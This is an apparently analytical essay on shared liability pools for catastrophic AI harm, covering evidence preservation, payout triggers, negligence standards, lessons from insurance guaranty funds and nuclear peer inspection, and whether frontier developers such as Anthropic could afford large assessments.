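The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing or deploying a model. If a developer couldn't produce the relevant records, a court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

Six years may be too short a time to keep records. Under the Institute's strict liability bill, victims would have six years to sue from the date they discovered their injury, or should have discovered it. If a developer released a model in January 2027, it could delete the records in January 2033, but someone who discovered an injury in late 2032 could sue until late 2038. The duty to keep records also applies only to developers, although the water company or the firm that built its agent might have the most useful log.

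A pool would weaken the penalty for missing records. If a court assumes the worst about a missing log, a bankrupt developer has nothing more to lose, and its rivals would pay the extra damages through the pool. The pool could protect those rivals by requiring members to store copies of key records with an independent custodian before any loss occurs. That would be expensive for companies that handle billions of requests, and users might object to having their conversations stored in another place.

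*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers require a forensic report before they settle a major claim. Investigators would examine the system's design, the outside events that triggered the failure, the agent's errors in reasoning or action, and management decisions such as ignoring a warning from a test. Tracing the error through the model's internal calculations is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are.

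Companies may not want such a report to exist. Lawyers in cyber insurance have sometimes helped to hide forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can likewise discourage AI developers from looking for risks. Disclosure rules can't solve that problem, because they can only force a company to hand over findings it already has.

### Who investigates, and what they can reveal

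The developer that caused the harm knows its model best, but it has a reason to blame someone else. Its rivals have the technical skill to investigate, but they would save money if the investigation blamed a company outside the pool, and they would learn a lot from examining a competitor's model. A pool would therefore need investigators who work for neither the developer nor its rivals. Australia has opened a forensic investigation of the Medicare breach with help from its signals intelligence agency, while a separate government taskforce reviews how the country handles such incidents.

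Investigators could inspect a model on the developer's premises and publish their conclusions without releasing the weights or source code. Claimants and the pool's other members would need a way to challenge those conclusions, so each side might appoint an expert who could see the evidence but not share it.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem after a biological attack. Future attackers could learn from a transcript that proved how the model had helped, and intelligence agencies might hold other evidence. In American civil cases, the government can withhold state secrets, and judges have sometimes dismissed lawsuits as a result. A special tribunal with security-cleared judges could read all the evidence and publish a short decision. But companies might then owe billions because of evidence they couldn't see, so they should at least have security-cleared lawyers at the hearings.

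### Possible triggers

Each of Trout's possible criteria for a "critical AI occurrence" would miss something. If the law listed types of failure, someone would have to diagnose the problem before the pool could pay, and the first disaster might involve a type that nobody had listed. The list might also exclude attacks carried out with a model's help, since the model may not have malfunctioned. Threats and targets are easier to identify, but a list of weapons and infrastructure would leave out the bookkeeping fault.

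Trout's inclusion of near misses makes sense as a reason to start an investigation, but it would achieve little as a trigger for payment, since a near miss leaves few losses to pay for and experts could argue for years about what might have happened.

Lawmakers and advocates have chosen different damage thresholds, although using a threshold looks simpler. The Illinois figures are from Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

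| Law or bill | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Not compared here |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | 100 killed or 500 seriously injured | Over $1 billion in 12 months | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction |

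The Institute's bill would add together all the deaths that one developer's models caused in a year, so deaths from a single fault could be counted together even if they happened in many places. But 100 deaths in unrelated incidents involving the same company's chatbots would also count as a catastrophe. Reaching a threshold also doesn't show that AI caused the damage. A pool that pays only when a developer runs out of money may not need a threshold, except to exclude small bankruptcies.

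An official could declare an AI catastrophe within days of getting the facts, but after the Medicare breach, Australian officials heard nothing from OpenAI for 84 days. A declaration would also cost a few powerful companies a lot of money, so they would lobby against it. Even a declaration that an AI agent had shut down the pumps might not establish whose model the agent used.

A court judgment against a developer would establish that it was responsible for the loss and that the claim was valid, but many cases never reach one. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over chatbots and harm to teenagers. If a pool paid only after a judgment, victims would have to refuse settlements to collect from it. If it also accepted settlements, a developer close to bankruptcy would have little reason to resist an inflated claim, because its rivals would pay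 it, so the rivals would need the right to contest the claim.

| Trigger | Agent shuts down pumps | Model helps make a weapon | Bookkeeping fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed technical failure | Only after a forensic study | Perhaps not, if the model worked as designed | If the list includes it |
| Listed threat or target | Yes | Yes | No |
| $1 billion of damage | Depends on how long the water is off | Probably | Only after someone adds up the losses |
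| Official declaration | Once officials know an agent was involved | Yes, but the evidence may be secret | Less likely without a visible emergency |
| Judgment against a developer | After years | After years, if victims can prove the link | Doubtful for purely financial losses |

These triggers would work better in sequence. A declaration could require companies to preserve evidence and let the pool make small advance payments to victims. A court or tribunal could then decide which developer was responsible and how much the others owed. If it found that no member's model was to blame, the pool would probably never recover the advances, so the advances would have to be small enough for members to accept losing them.

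### Should victims have to prove negligence?

Friedman's pool would pay nothing until a court found a developer liable, so its value to victims depends on what they must prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the decisions about design and safety were made inside a few laboratories. The Institute's strict liability bill would treat frontier AI development like blasting or storing explosives, and a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

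Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which may be the hardest part after a biological attack. The Institute's product liability bill would help in cases where a developer blames someone else's changes to its model. The developer would have to prove that those changes were substantial and caused the harm, and routine fine-tuning would not be enough. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if security was inadequate, and they similarly want AI companies to bear clear responsibility for harm that others do with their systems.

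European lawmakers have also tried to make claims easier to prove. Tran describes reforms that lower the standard of evidence or make the company disprove a presumption against it. The EU revised its product liability rules along these lines but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main standard, partly because AI models have benefits that their developers don't capture. Suppose a user asks for code that could help attack or defend a computer network. A strictly liable developer has a strong reason to refuse, even if most people who ask are defenders. Under negligence, a court can weigh the benefits of answering against the risks.

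Ramakrishnan argues that victims need not always search for internal documents to prove negligence. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer that the developer was careless. Courts also tend to demand less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly negligent. In *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Negligence could therefore help the victims of an attack more than strict liability would if judges demanded stronger proof of causation under strict liability, though Ramakrishnan calls that response from judges speculative.

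Weil objects that some AI failures are impossible to predict or prevent with current science, so a court may find no precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, and has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. But no court has decided a case about an AI catastrophe, so the absence of this defence so far is weak evidence of what would happen in one.

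Ramakrishnan also applies Shavell's point that a negligence rule gives judgment-proof firms more reason to be careful. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three sets of safety measures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
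| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the basic measures are cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, rather than face an expected $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive measures, the developer is better off choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the stronger options. On these figures, it encourages only the advanced one, unless the developer cares about more than money.

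The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3444 and later supported by OpenAI, would protect developers much further. It would free a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under such a law, a pool that paid only when a developer was liable would cover very few disasters.

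Even under an ordinary negligence standard, victims would get nothing from such a pool if a careful developer caused a catastrophe. As a compromise, an AI pool could pay victims without proof of negligence and, like California's wildfire fund, leave the question of carelessness until later. A careless developer would then have to repay as much as it could. Careful developers would keep the advantage that Ramakrishnan wants them to have. But the other members would have to pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, so they might press one another to withhold useful models.

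## Does pooling make its members more careful?

Members of a pool can press one another to be careful only if they can see what the others are doing and have some way to make them change. Otherwise a pool may make its members less careful, because each firm can leave the others to pay part of the cost of its accidents.

Both effects are possible in the six-firm example, where the risk at one firm costs each of the other five an expected $10 million a year. A precaution that halved the chance of an accident would save each of them $5 million a year. But if inspecting the firm costs $8 million a year, no single rival will do it, although the five together would save $25 million. With fifty other members instead of five, each would save only $500,000 and have less reason to act alone. Unless the members pay for inspectors jointly, each may wait for another to inspect the firm.

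Friedman points out that even without a pool, judgment-proof firms have a reason to be careless, because the public bears the losses they can't pay. A pool shifts those losses to their rivals, who understand the technology and may be able to reduce the risk.

### How insurers behaved once guaranty associations existed

Guaranty associations offer useful evidence on moral hazard because states created them at different times. They also charge safe and risky insurers at the same rate.

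Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after states passed guaranty fund laws. The rise was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. States passed the laws in different years between 1969 and 1982, so a single economic shock is unlikely to explain the change.

An insurer close to failure has a further temptation. It collects premiums now and pays claims later, so selling a policy is a way of borrowing from the customer. Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, express this with a simple equation. Let *P* be premiums, *C* the cost of running the business, *r* the interest rate and *L* the claims a year later. In a competitive market,

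(*P* − *C*) × (1 + *r*) = expected *L*.

An insurer with $100 million of premiums, $25 million of costs and 5% interest can pay $78.75 million of claims. If it is desperate for cash, it can attract customers by selling the same cover for $80 million. It will then have only $57.75 million for the claims, but it won't face the shortfall until later, when the guaranty association may have to pay. Customers have little reason to refuse the bargain if the association protects them.

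Bohn and Hall looked for this pattern in 135 insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. For more than 35% of them, premium income had grown by over half, after inflation, in the two years before they failed. That was more than twice the share among solvent insurers of similar size. The 47 fast-growing failures had moved into business such as car liability, where claims can take years to settle. Such business rose from 31% to 70% of their premiums, while fast-growing insurers that survived barely changed their mix. States with more examiners per insurer had fewer of these fast-growing failures, but the effect was modest. Having 10% more examiners was associated with about a 2% lower chance of fast growth.

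Bohn and Hall acknowledge that none of this proves the guaranty associations caused the risky growth. Many customers might buy the cheapest car insurance without checking the insurer's finances even if no association existed. Christopher McGhee, an investment banker who commented on the paper, noted that about half the states barred agents from telling customers about the associations.

More recent evidence also suggests a limited effect. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared business that the associations protect with business they don't. Overall, the protection made little difference to how insurers' growth responded to their financial strength. But unprotected business grew more slowly than protected business after a downgrade from A−, a key threshold for the rating agency A.M. Best. The difference was as much as 14.9% for commercial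 insurers.

### Did the surviving insurers watch their rivals?

Surviving insurers pay when a rival fails, so they have a reason to stop rivals from taking excessive risks. In some states, though, tax credits pass most of the cost to taxpayers. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1996), in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, found that life insurers' portfolios had less overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay. Insurers there held more risky assets, but they also held more capital. This is consistent with insurers watching one another more closely when their own money is at stake, though the states may have differed in other ways.

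Home insurers seem to have reacted differently. In *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025) studied 48 insolvencies between 2000 and 2016. They compared each solvent insurer's business in states where the failing company had operated with the same insurer's business elsewhere. Relative to the other states, solvent insurers' premiums in the affected states fell by 6.5% a year once the company was in distress and by 10.5% after the insolvency. Few insurers left a state altogether, but selling less could reduce their share of the bill or postpone part of it.

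The charge itself appears to have caused much of the reduction. Reductions were more than twice as large in states that gave no tax credit, and there was no significant reduction in New York, which collects the money in advance. Insurers also cut back after failures unrelated to storms, such as one that followed an accounting error.

These insurers had little opportunity to monitor their rivals, because state insurance departments do the inspecting. McGhee contrasts the associations with reinsurers, which review an insurer's private information every year and can change their terms or withdraw. Assessing members without giving them such powers may encourage them to reduce their own exposure rather than intervene with the risky firm.

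### Reactor owners inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects every plant. This gave the owners the power that insurers lacked. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

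An INPO team of around 20 people inspects each site about every two years. The team spends two weeks there and several more weeks preparing and writing up the results. A third of its members are permanent inspectors and the rest are on loan from the industry. Those who join for a single inspection can't work for the utility that runs the plant. In 2010 INPO had a budget of $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then operating.

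INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president reads out the grades in private to the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 at the time. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. About 40% of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Other utilities may lend staff to a plant that is doing badly.

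Owners also have a financial incentive to earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, insures them against damage to their own plants, decontamination costs and interruptions to power. It charges less for sites with top INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the owner's cover. No owner had tried this when the commission reported.

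INPO's influence was evident in its dealings with Philadelphia Electric over the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, so they held more inspections and sent more warnings. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

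The liability pool seems to have had little to do with this. Congress made reactor owners share liability in 1975, but the owners didn't create INPO until after Three Mile Island, an accident that cost the other owners nothing in assessments. They were afraid that another accident would turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. A plant graded 4 also owes the same assessment under the Price-Anderson Act as a plant graded 1. The discount for good grades comes from NEIL, which insures the owners' property and does not pay claims from the public.

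### Did peer inspection make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010 the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced about 91%. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

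The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* describes a similar improvement but emphasises the agency's own tougher rules. The NRC and INPO both have an interest in taking credit. Their effects are hard to separate because every owner belonged to INPO, leaving no outside plants for comparison, and both kinds of oversight increased after the same accident.

Research on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island has mostly examined the government's role. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently increased federal safety regulation. State commissions also began to disallow more of the utilities' operating costs. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, say the NRC led the safety drive after the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022)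 suggests that plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954.

INPO may still have contributed, but the Peach Bottom case shows that some of its influence came from the NRC's power to close a plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, said INPO complements government regulation but does not replace it.

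The National Commission also describes industries where self-policing failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later as a failure, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while also lobbying against stricter rules. Industry officials told the National Commission that the institute's standards had fallen to a level almost any operator could meet. INPO avoids this conflict of interest by refusing to advocate for nuclear power.

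Evidence on other mutuals is more limited. Trout reports that even Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers in general are good regulators, largely accept that mutuals can be. The guaranty studies are partly consistent with this, since they found no significant rise in mutual insurers' investment risk after the new laws. But that finding concerns how mutuals invest their own money, and is only weak evidence of how well they monitor the firms they insure. Mutuals may also form mainly in industries whose members already trust one another, in which case their good record would partly reflect who joins.

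### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers probably won't set prices in ways that encourage AI developers to reduce safety risks. They point mainly to cyber insurance, where insurers struggled to judge fast-changing risks and sometimes put more effort into limiting a client's legal liability than into preventing harm.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurance can still improve safety if firms were taking too little care to begin with. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has no reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Safety research by one AI developer similarly benefits its rivals, so an insurer that covered several developers would have more reason to fund it than any single developer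 would.

Trout also thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but they now scan clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could likewise pay experts to attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. Even a premium based only on a company's size would make risky expansion more expensive, although careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same amount.

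Trout's best evidence that insurers can price disasters without much data comes from the nuclear industry. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers were roughly right. This suggests that people with money at stake may be less optimistic than officials, though it is a single estimate of a rare event.

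Trout's optimism depends on several conditions. The law would have to state clearly who is liable, preferably without requiring proof of fault, and make developers disclose safety information. Insurers would need to share incident data and study possible disasters. They would also have to cover catastrophes, which is why Trout proposes a mutual.

With those conditions, the two sides' positions are fairly close. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that ordinary liability insurance will reduce AI risk, and Trout agrees that it won't without government help. They still disagree about how much a specially designed insurer could reduce that risk, and the strongest evidence that one would work comes from the nuclear industry, which the NRC was already regulating closely.

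### Would shared liability slow a race between developers?

AI developers may hurry because they expect the first company with a much better model to win most of the market. A developer that stops for more tests risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, who held back on AI and humanoid robots because he feared the consequences, then decided the technology was coming whether or not he took part.

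Shared liability gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be safe. If all six firms in the example are equally risky, each faces an expected cost of $30 million a year for its own accidents and $50 million for those of the other five. A firm that invents a tool that halves the risk of disaster would save $15 million a year by keeping it secret and $40 million by sharing it with everyone. Without the pool, sharing the tool would save the firm nothing extra and might help its competitors.

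This is the most convincing part of Friedman's argument, but it works less well for a developer deciding whether to delay its own model. If a three-month delay would cost it $1 billion in profit, saving a few million dollars in expected charges won't change its mind. Its rivals would benefit from the delay through lower expected charges and more customers, so they would urge it to be careful while they kept racing. Developers could avoid this by all agreeing to run the same tests before release. A pool would make such an agreement more attractive, but each developer would still need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

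### Safeguards against carelessness

Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the responsible developer pay until it is bankrupt. This risks losing the developer's safety research or leaving its staff and technology with a worse owner, which could happen quickly at an AI company because staff can resign and models are easy to copy. But a bankruptcy court could keep the laboratory running and restrict who may buy it, while still wiping out the shareholders so that owners have a reason to be careful.

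Making rivals pay earlier would weaken that reason. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and halves a 1% chance of disaster. The table shows whether a developer with $3 billion would pay for it under three rules.

| Rule | Cost of a disaster to the developer | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays all it has | $3 billion | $15 million | Yes |
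| Rivals pay after $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | No |
| Rivals pay after $1.5 billion, and it repays $1.5 billion over ten years | About $2.7 billion | $13.3 million | Yes |

In the last row, the developer is assumed to repay $150 million a year without interest, and the payments are discounted at 5% a year. Treating the rivals' money as a loan, as Friedman suggests, therefore restores most of the incentive, as long as the developer survives and earns enough to repay. Japan's experience is discouraging, since TEPCO's special contribution started at zero.

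Friedman would also charge safer developers a smaller share of the cost of their rivals' disasters. In the earlier example, the developer refused to pay for a $25 million precaution because the precaution would save it only $15 million. If taking the precaution also cut the developer's share of other firms' bills by a fifth, it would save another $10 million and break even. A larger discount would make the precaution worthwhile. But if shares were based only on computing power and revenue, the developer would get no discount for the precaution.

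### What rival developers would have to accept

Peer inspection was easier for electric utilities than it would be for AI developers, because most utilities sold power in their own territories and did not compete for the same customers. INPO's visiting inspectors took better methods back to their own utilities, and everyone gained. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic might take back its training methods, which Anthropic would regard as theft.

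INPO's confidentiality rules would only partly protect AI developers. INPO tells the industry what it has learned from an inspection without naming the plant, and it lets NEIL look at the grades in its office but does not provide copies. There are so few frontier AI developers that removing a name would rarely hide which company had the problem. An AI inspectorate would probably have to rely on permanent staff and bar them from joining a competitor of a company they inspected for some time afterwards. INPO matches industry salaries to attract experts, and doing the same for AI researchers would be expensive.

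Secrecy also has a drawback for the public, since nobody outside the industry sees INPO's grades. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. AI inspectors would need a similar duty to warn an agency that could order a developer to stop. Otherwise, members might agree to keep bad news among themselves.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, could also be an obstacle. If developers agreed to delay their models, customers might complain that they had conspired to limit supply. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests that Congress add an explicit exemption. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. That would help a mutual set premiums and safety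 conditions, though an agreement among developers to postpone training might still not be covered.

The Act does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. This would make it harder for the mutual to threaten to cancel a member's cover, the threat that makes NEIL effective. If the law required insurance, losing cover could put a developer out of business, and its competitors on the mutual's board would gain its customers. The mutual would need published standards and an independent appeal process to use that power fairly.

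If there are only five developers, the engineers who grade a rival this year may be graded by that rival's engineers next year, which gives both sides a reason to be lenient. One developer might also control the mutual if votes depended on premiums. In the earlier example of four firms, the largest had half the revenue and would have half the votes. Giving each member one vote would prevent that, but it would also let small developers impose costs on the largest. Adding businesses that use AI would dilute the largest developer's power, though most would know too little about training frontier models to inspect one. Independent directors with a majority of the votes could deal with both problems, if the developers were willing to let outsiders decide how much they pay.

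## How large an AI loss could a pool bear?

Reactor owners owe at most $158 million for each reactor. If Congress charged six frontier developers that much each, it would raise $948 million. That is less than the smallest property loss that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic, which is just over $1 billion. The nuclear pool can raise $15 billion because 95 reactors belong to it. To match that, each of the six developers would have to owe $2.5 billion.

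### What a catastrophe might cost

Estimates of AI losses are scarce, and most are based on other kinds of disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that private markets could bear a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Above about $50 billion, it predicts that governments would provide most of the money. In its worst case with a dollar estimate, a disaster does roughly $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years.

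That figure rests on an analogy with modelled cyberattacks and the attacks of 11 September 2001, not on a model of an AI accident. After such an accident, insurers would suddenly exclude AI, so companies that need insurance to satisfy their lenders or customers would stop using AI. Regulators would clamp down, and investors would pull out their money.

The 2001 attacks only partly support the claim that $100 billion of damage could cost $3 trillion, which would require a ratio of 30. In 2026 dollars, the report puts the property loss at $42 billion and the loss of life at $14 billion. Lost output brings the total to about $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct loss. The ratio could well be higher for AI than for terrorism, because the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, but 30 is closer to a guess than an estimate.

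A pool that pays liability claims would owe far less than the trillions, because courts rarely award damages for a general economic slowdown. The $100 billion figure is therefore a better test of what the pool could bear.

Other disasters suggest that direct losses could be larger. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a model of an attack on nuclear power plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion. Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion of direct, health-related losses in the United States, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An AI model could conceivably help someone attack a power plant or make a pathogen, though neither figure is a forecast for AI.

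### What the developers could pay

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is the only independent frontier developer with detailed public accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's revenue and total commitments from the amended filing. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) adds the company's cash and payment due dates, and Anthropic (2026) gives the proceeds of its share sales.

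| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.9 billion |
| New money from share sales in November, before fees | $117.6 billion |
| Commitments due within 12 months of 30 September | $69.8 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
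| All commitments | $895.4 billion |

If six developers split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe about $16.7 billion. If the one at fault went bankrupt and paid nothing, the other five would owe $20 billion each. The table below assumes six equal shares and compares each share with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| Loss | Where the figure comes from | Share for each of six | Anthropic's revenue over |
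|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | SB 53's damage threshold | $167 million | Less than a day |
| $50 billion | Level at which governments would have to pay most of it | $8.3 billion | Six weeks |
| $100 billion | Direct damage in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | $16.7 billion | Three months |
| $240 billion | Modelled attack on nuclear plants | $40 billion | Seven months |
| $10 trillion | Covid-19 in the United States | $1.67 trillion | 25 years |

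Anthropic could pay a $16.7 billion assessment today. Its cash, investments and proceeds from new shares come to about $249.5 billion, and the assessment would take less than 7% of that. But it has already promised much of this money to suppliers, and it needs another $198 billion by the end of 2030 to meet its existing commitments, not counting staff pay. The assessment would raise that amount to nearly $215 billion.

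Some of the commitments could shrink. Of the total, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or carries termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For example, from 2027 Anthropic can end a contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, while its $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). But the total excludes at least $145 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on chips from Google and AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

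Much less is public about OpenAI. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October and that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Those figures don't cover its cash or commitments. Google is easier to judge because it has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic alone, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A company that can invest that much in a competitor could presumably find $16.7 billion. Smaller developers might not be able to pay, and the others would then have to cover their shares.

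The NRC's test of whether reactor owners can afford their assessments would be useless here because it starts from net income, which can fall when a company becomes more valuable. Anthropic would fail the test because it reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because the company's rising value had made its convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares, worth more. A more useful test would estimate how much cash each member would have left after its fixed payments, both in an ordinary year and in a year when its revenue collapsed.

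### Payment over several years

The nuclear pool's yearly limit of $24.7 million per reactor would be far too low for six AI companies. If each company paid that amount, they would raise $148 million a year and need about 675 years to pay $100 billion.

A law could instead keep the nuclear pool's proportions, with each member paying just under 16% of its maximum each year. Each developer would then pay about $2.6 billion a year towards its $16.7 billion. Victims would share $15.6 billion in the first year and get the last of their money with the seventh payment. If the first payment came immediately and interest rates were 5%, the payments would together be worth about $88 billion on the day of the disaster. The delay would hurt victims more than that figure suggests if they needed to rebuild a house or pay for treatment right away.

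Borrowing against the later payments would get money to victims sooner, but lenders would charge for the risk that developers might fail before making them. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that the investment company Blackstone expects Anthropic's credit rating to be BB+, just below investment grade, and that is before any disaster. The pool's bonds would be safer if the law let the pool make up for a bankrupt developer's missing payments by charging the other developers, or everyone who buys AI services.

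### A disaster that also hits the payers

All these calculations assume that the developers can still pay after the disaster. Suppose the five remaining firms owe $20 billion each, and each has a 20% chance of being unable to pay. The pool would collect $80 billion on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five default and the pool collects nothing is 1 in 3,125. If a single shock would make either all of them default or none, the average is still $80 billion, but the chance of collecting nothing rises to 1 in 5.

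How closely the developers' revenues would rise and fall together would depend on the disaster. If one company's model had a fault, its customers might switch to a rival. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most businesses building AI applications keep a second provider ready, so the surviving developers might gain revenue just when their assessments came due. But if an AI-designed pathogen killed thousands of people, customers and governments might turn against the whole industry. Three companies supply the models for most deployments, so if they couldn't pay their assessments, few other members would have enough revenue to cover the shortfall.

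The lost revenue could cost a developer more than the assessment. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion on 31 October. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. At October's rate, losing those five would cost around $20 billion a year. Its suppliers would still expect payment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is more than its annual rate of revenue in October.

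Share prices can fall without any disaster. According to The Paypers, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimate to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes sell-offs across the AI sector in the same weeks.

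Even so, a large company could lose most of its value and still raise the money, if investors were willing to buy its shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Selling $16.7 billion of new shares would have meant raising 1.3% of that value. After an 80% fall, the same sale would equal about 6% of the company's remaining value.

The likely members also invest in one another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Anthropic caused a catastrophe and failed, Google could lose its investment and a major customer, and then have to pay into the pool. Google is probably rich enough to pay anyway. But a regulator that added up the members' assets would count some value twice, because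 Google's assets include its stake in Anthropic.

### Where to set the cap

A cap on what the responsible developer owes has a different purpose from a cap on what its rivals owe, and the two need not be equal.

Trout doubted in 2024 that a cap far above $200 billion would make the responsible developer take more care, because extra liability probably does little to increase spending on preventing very rare disasters. The plan also requires a cap well above what developers could pay on their own, with compulsory insurance covering the difference.

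Developers have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's market value would have to fall about 85% from its first-day close to drop below $200 billion. Under Trout's rule, the cap should now be much higher unless a catastrophe would wipe out nearly all of that value, which is possible.

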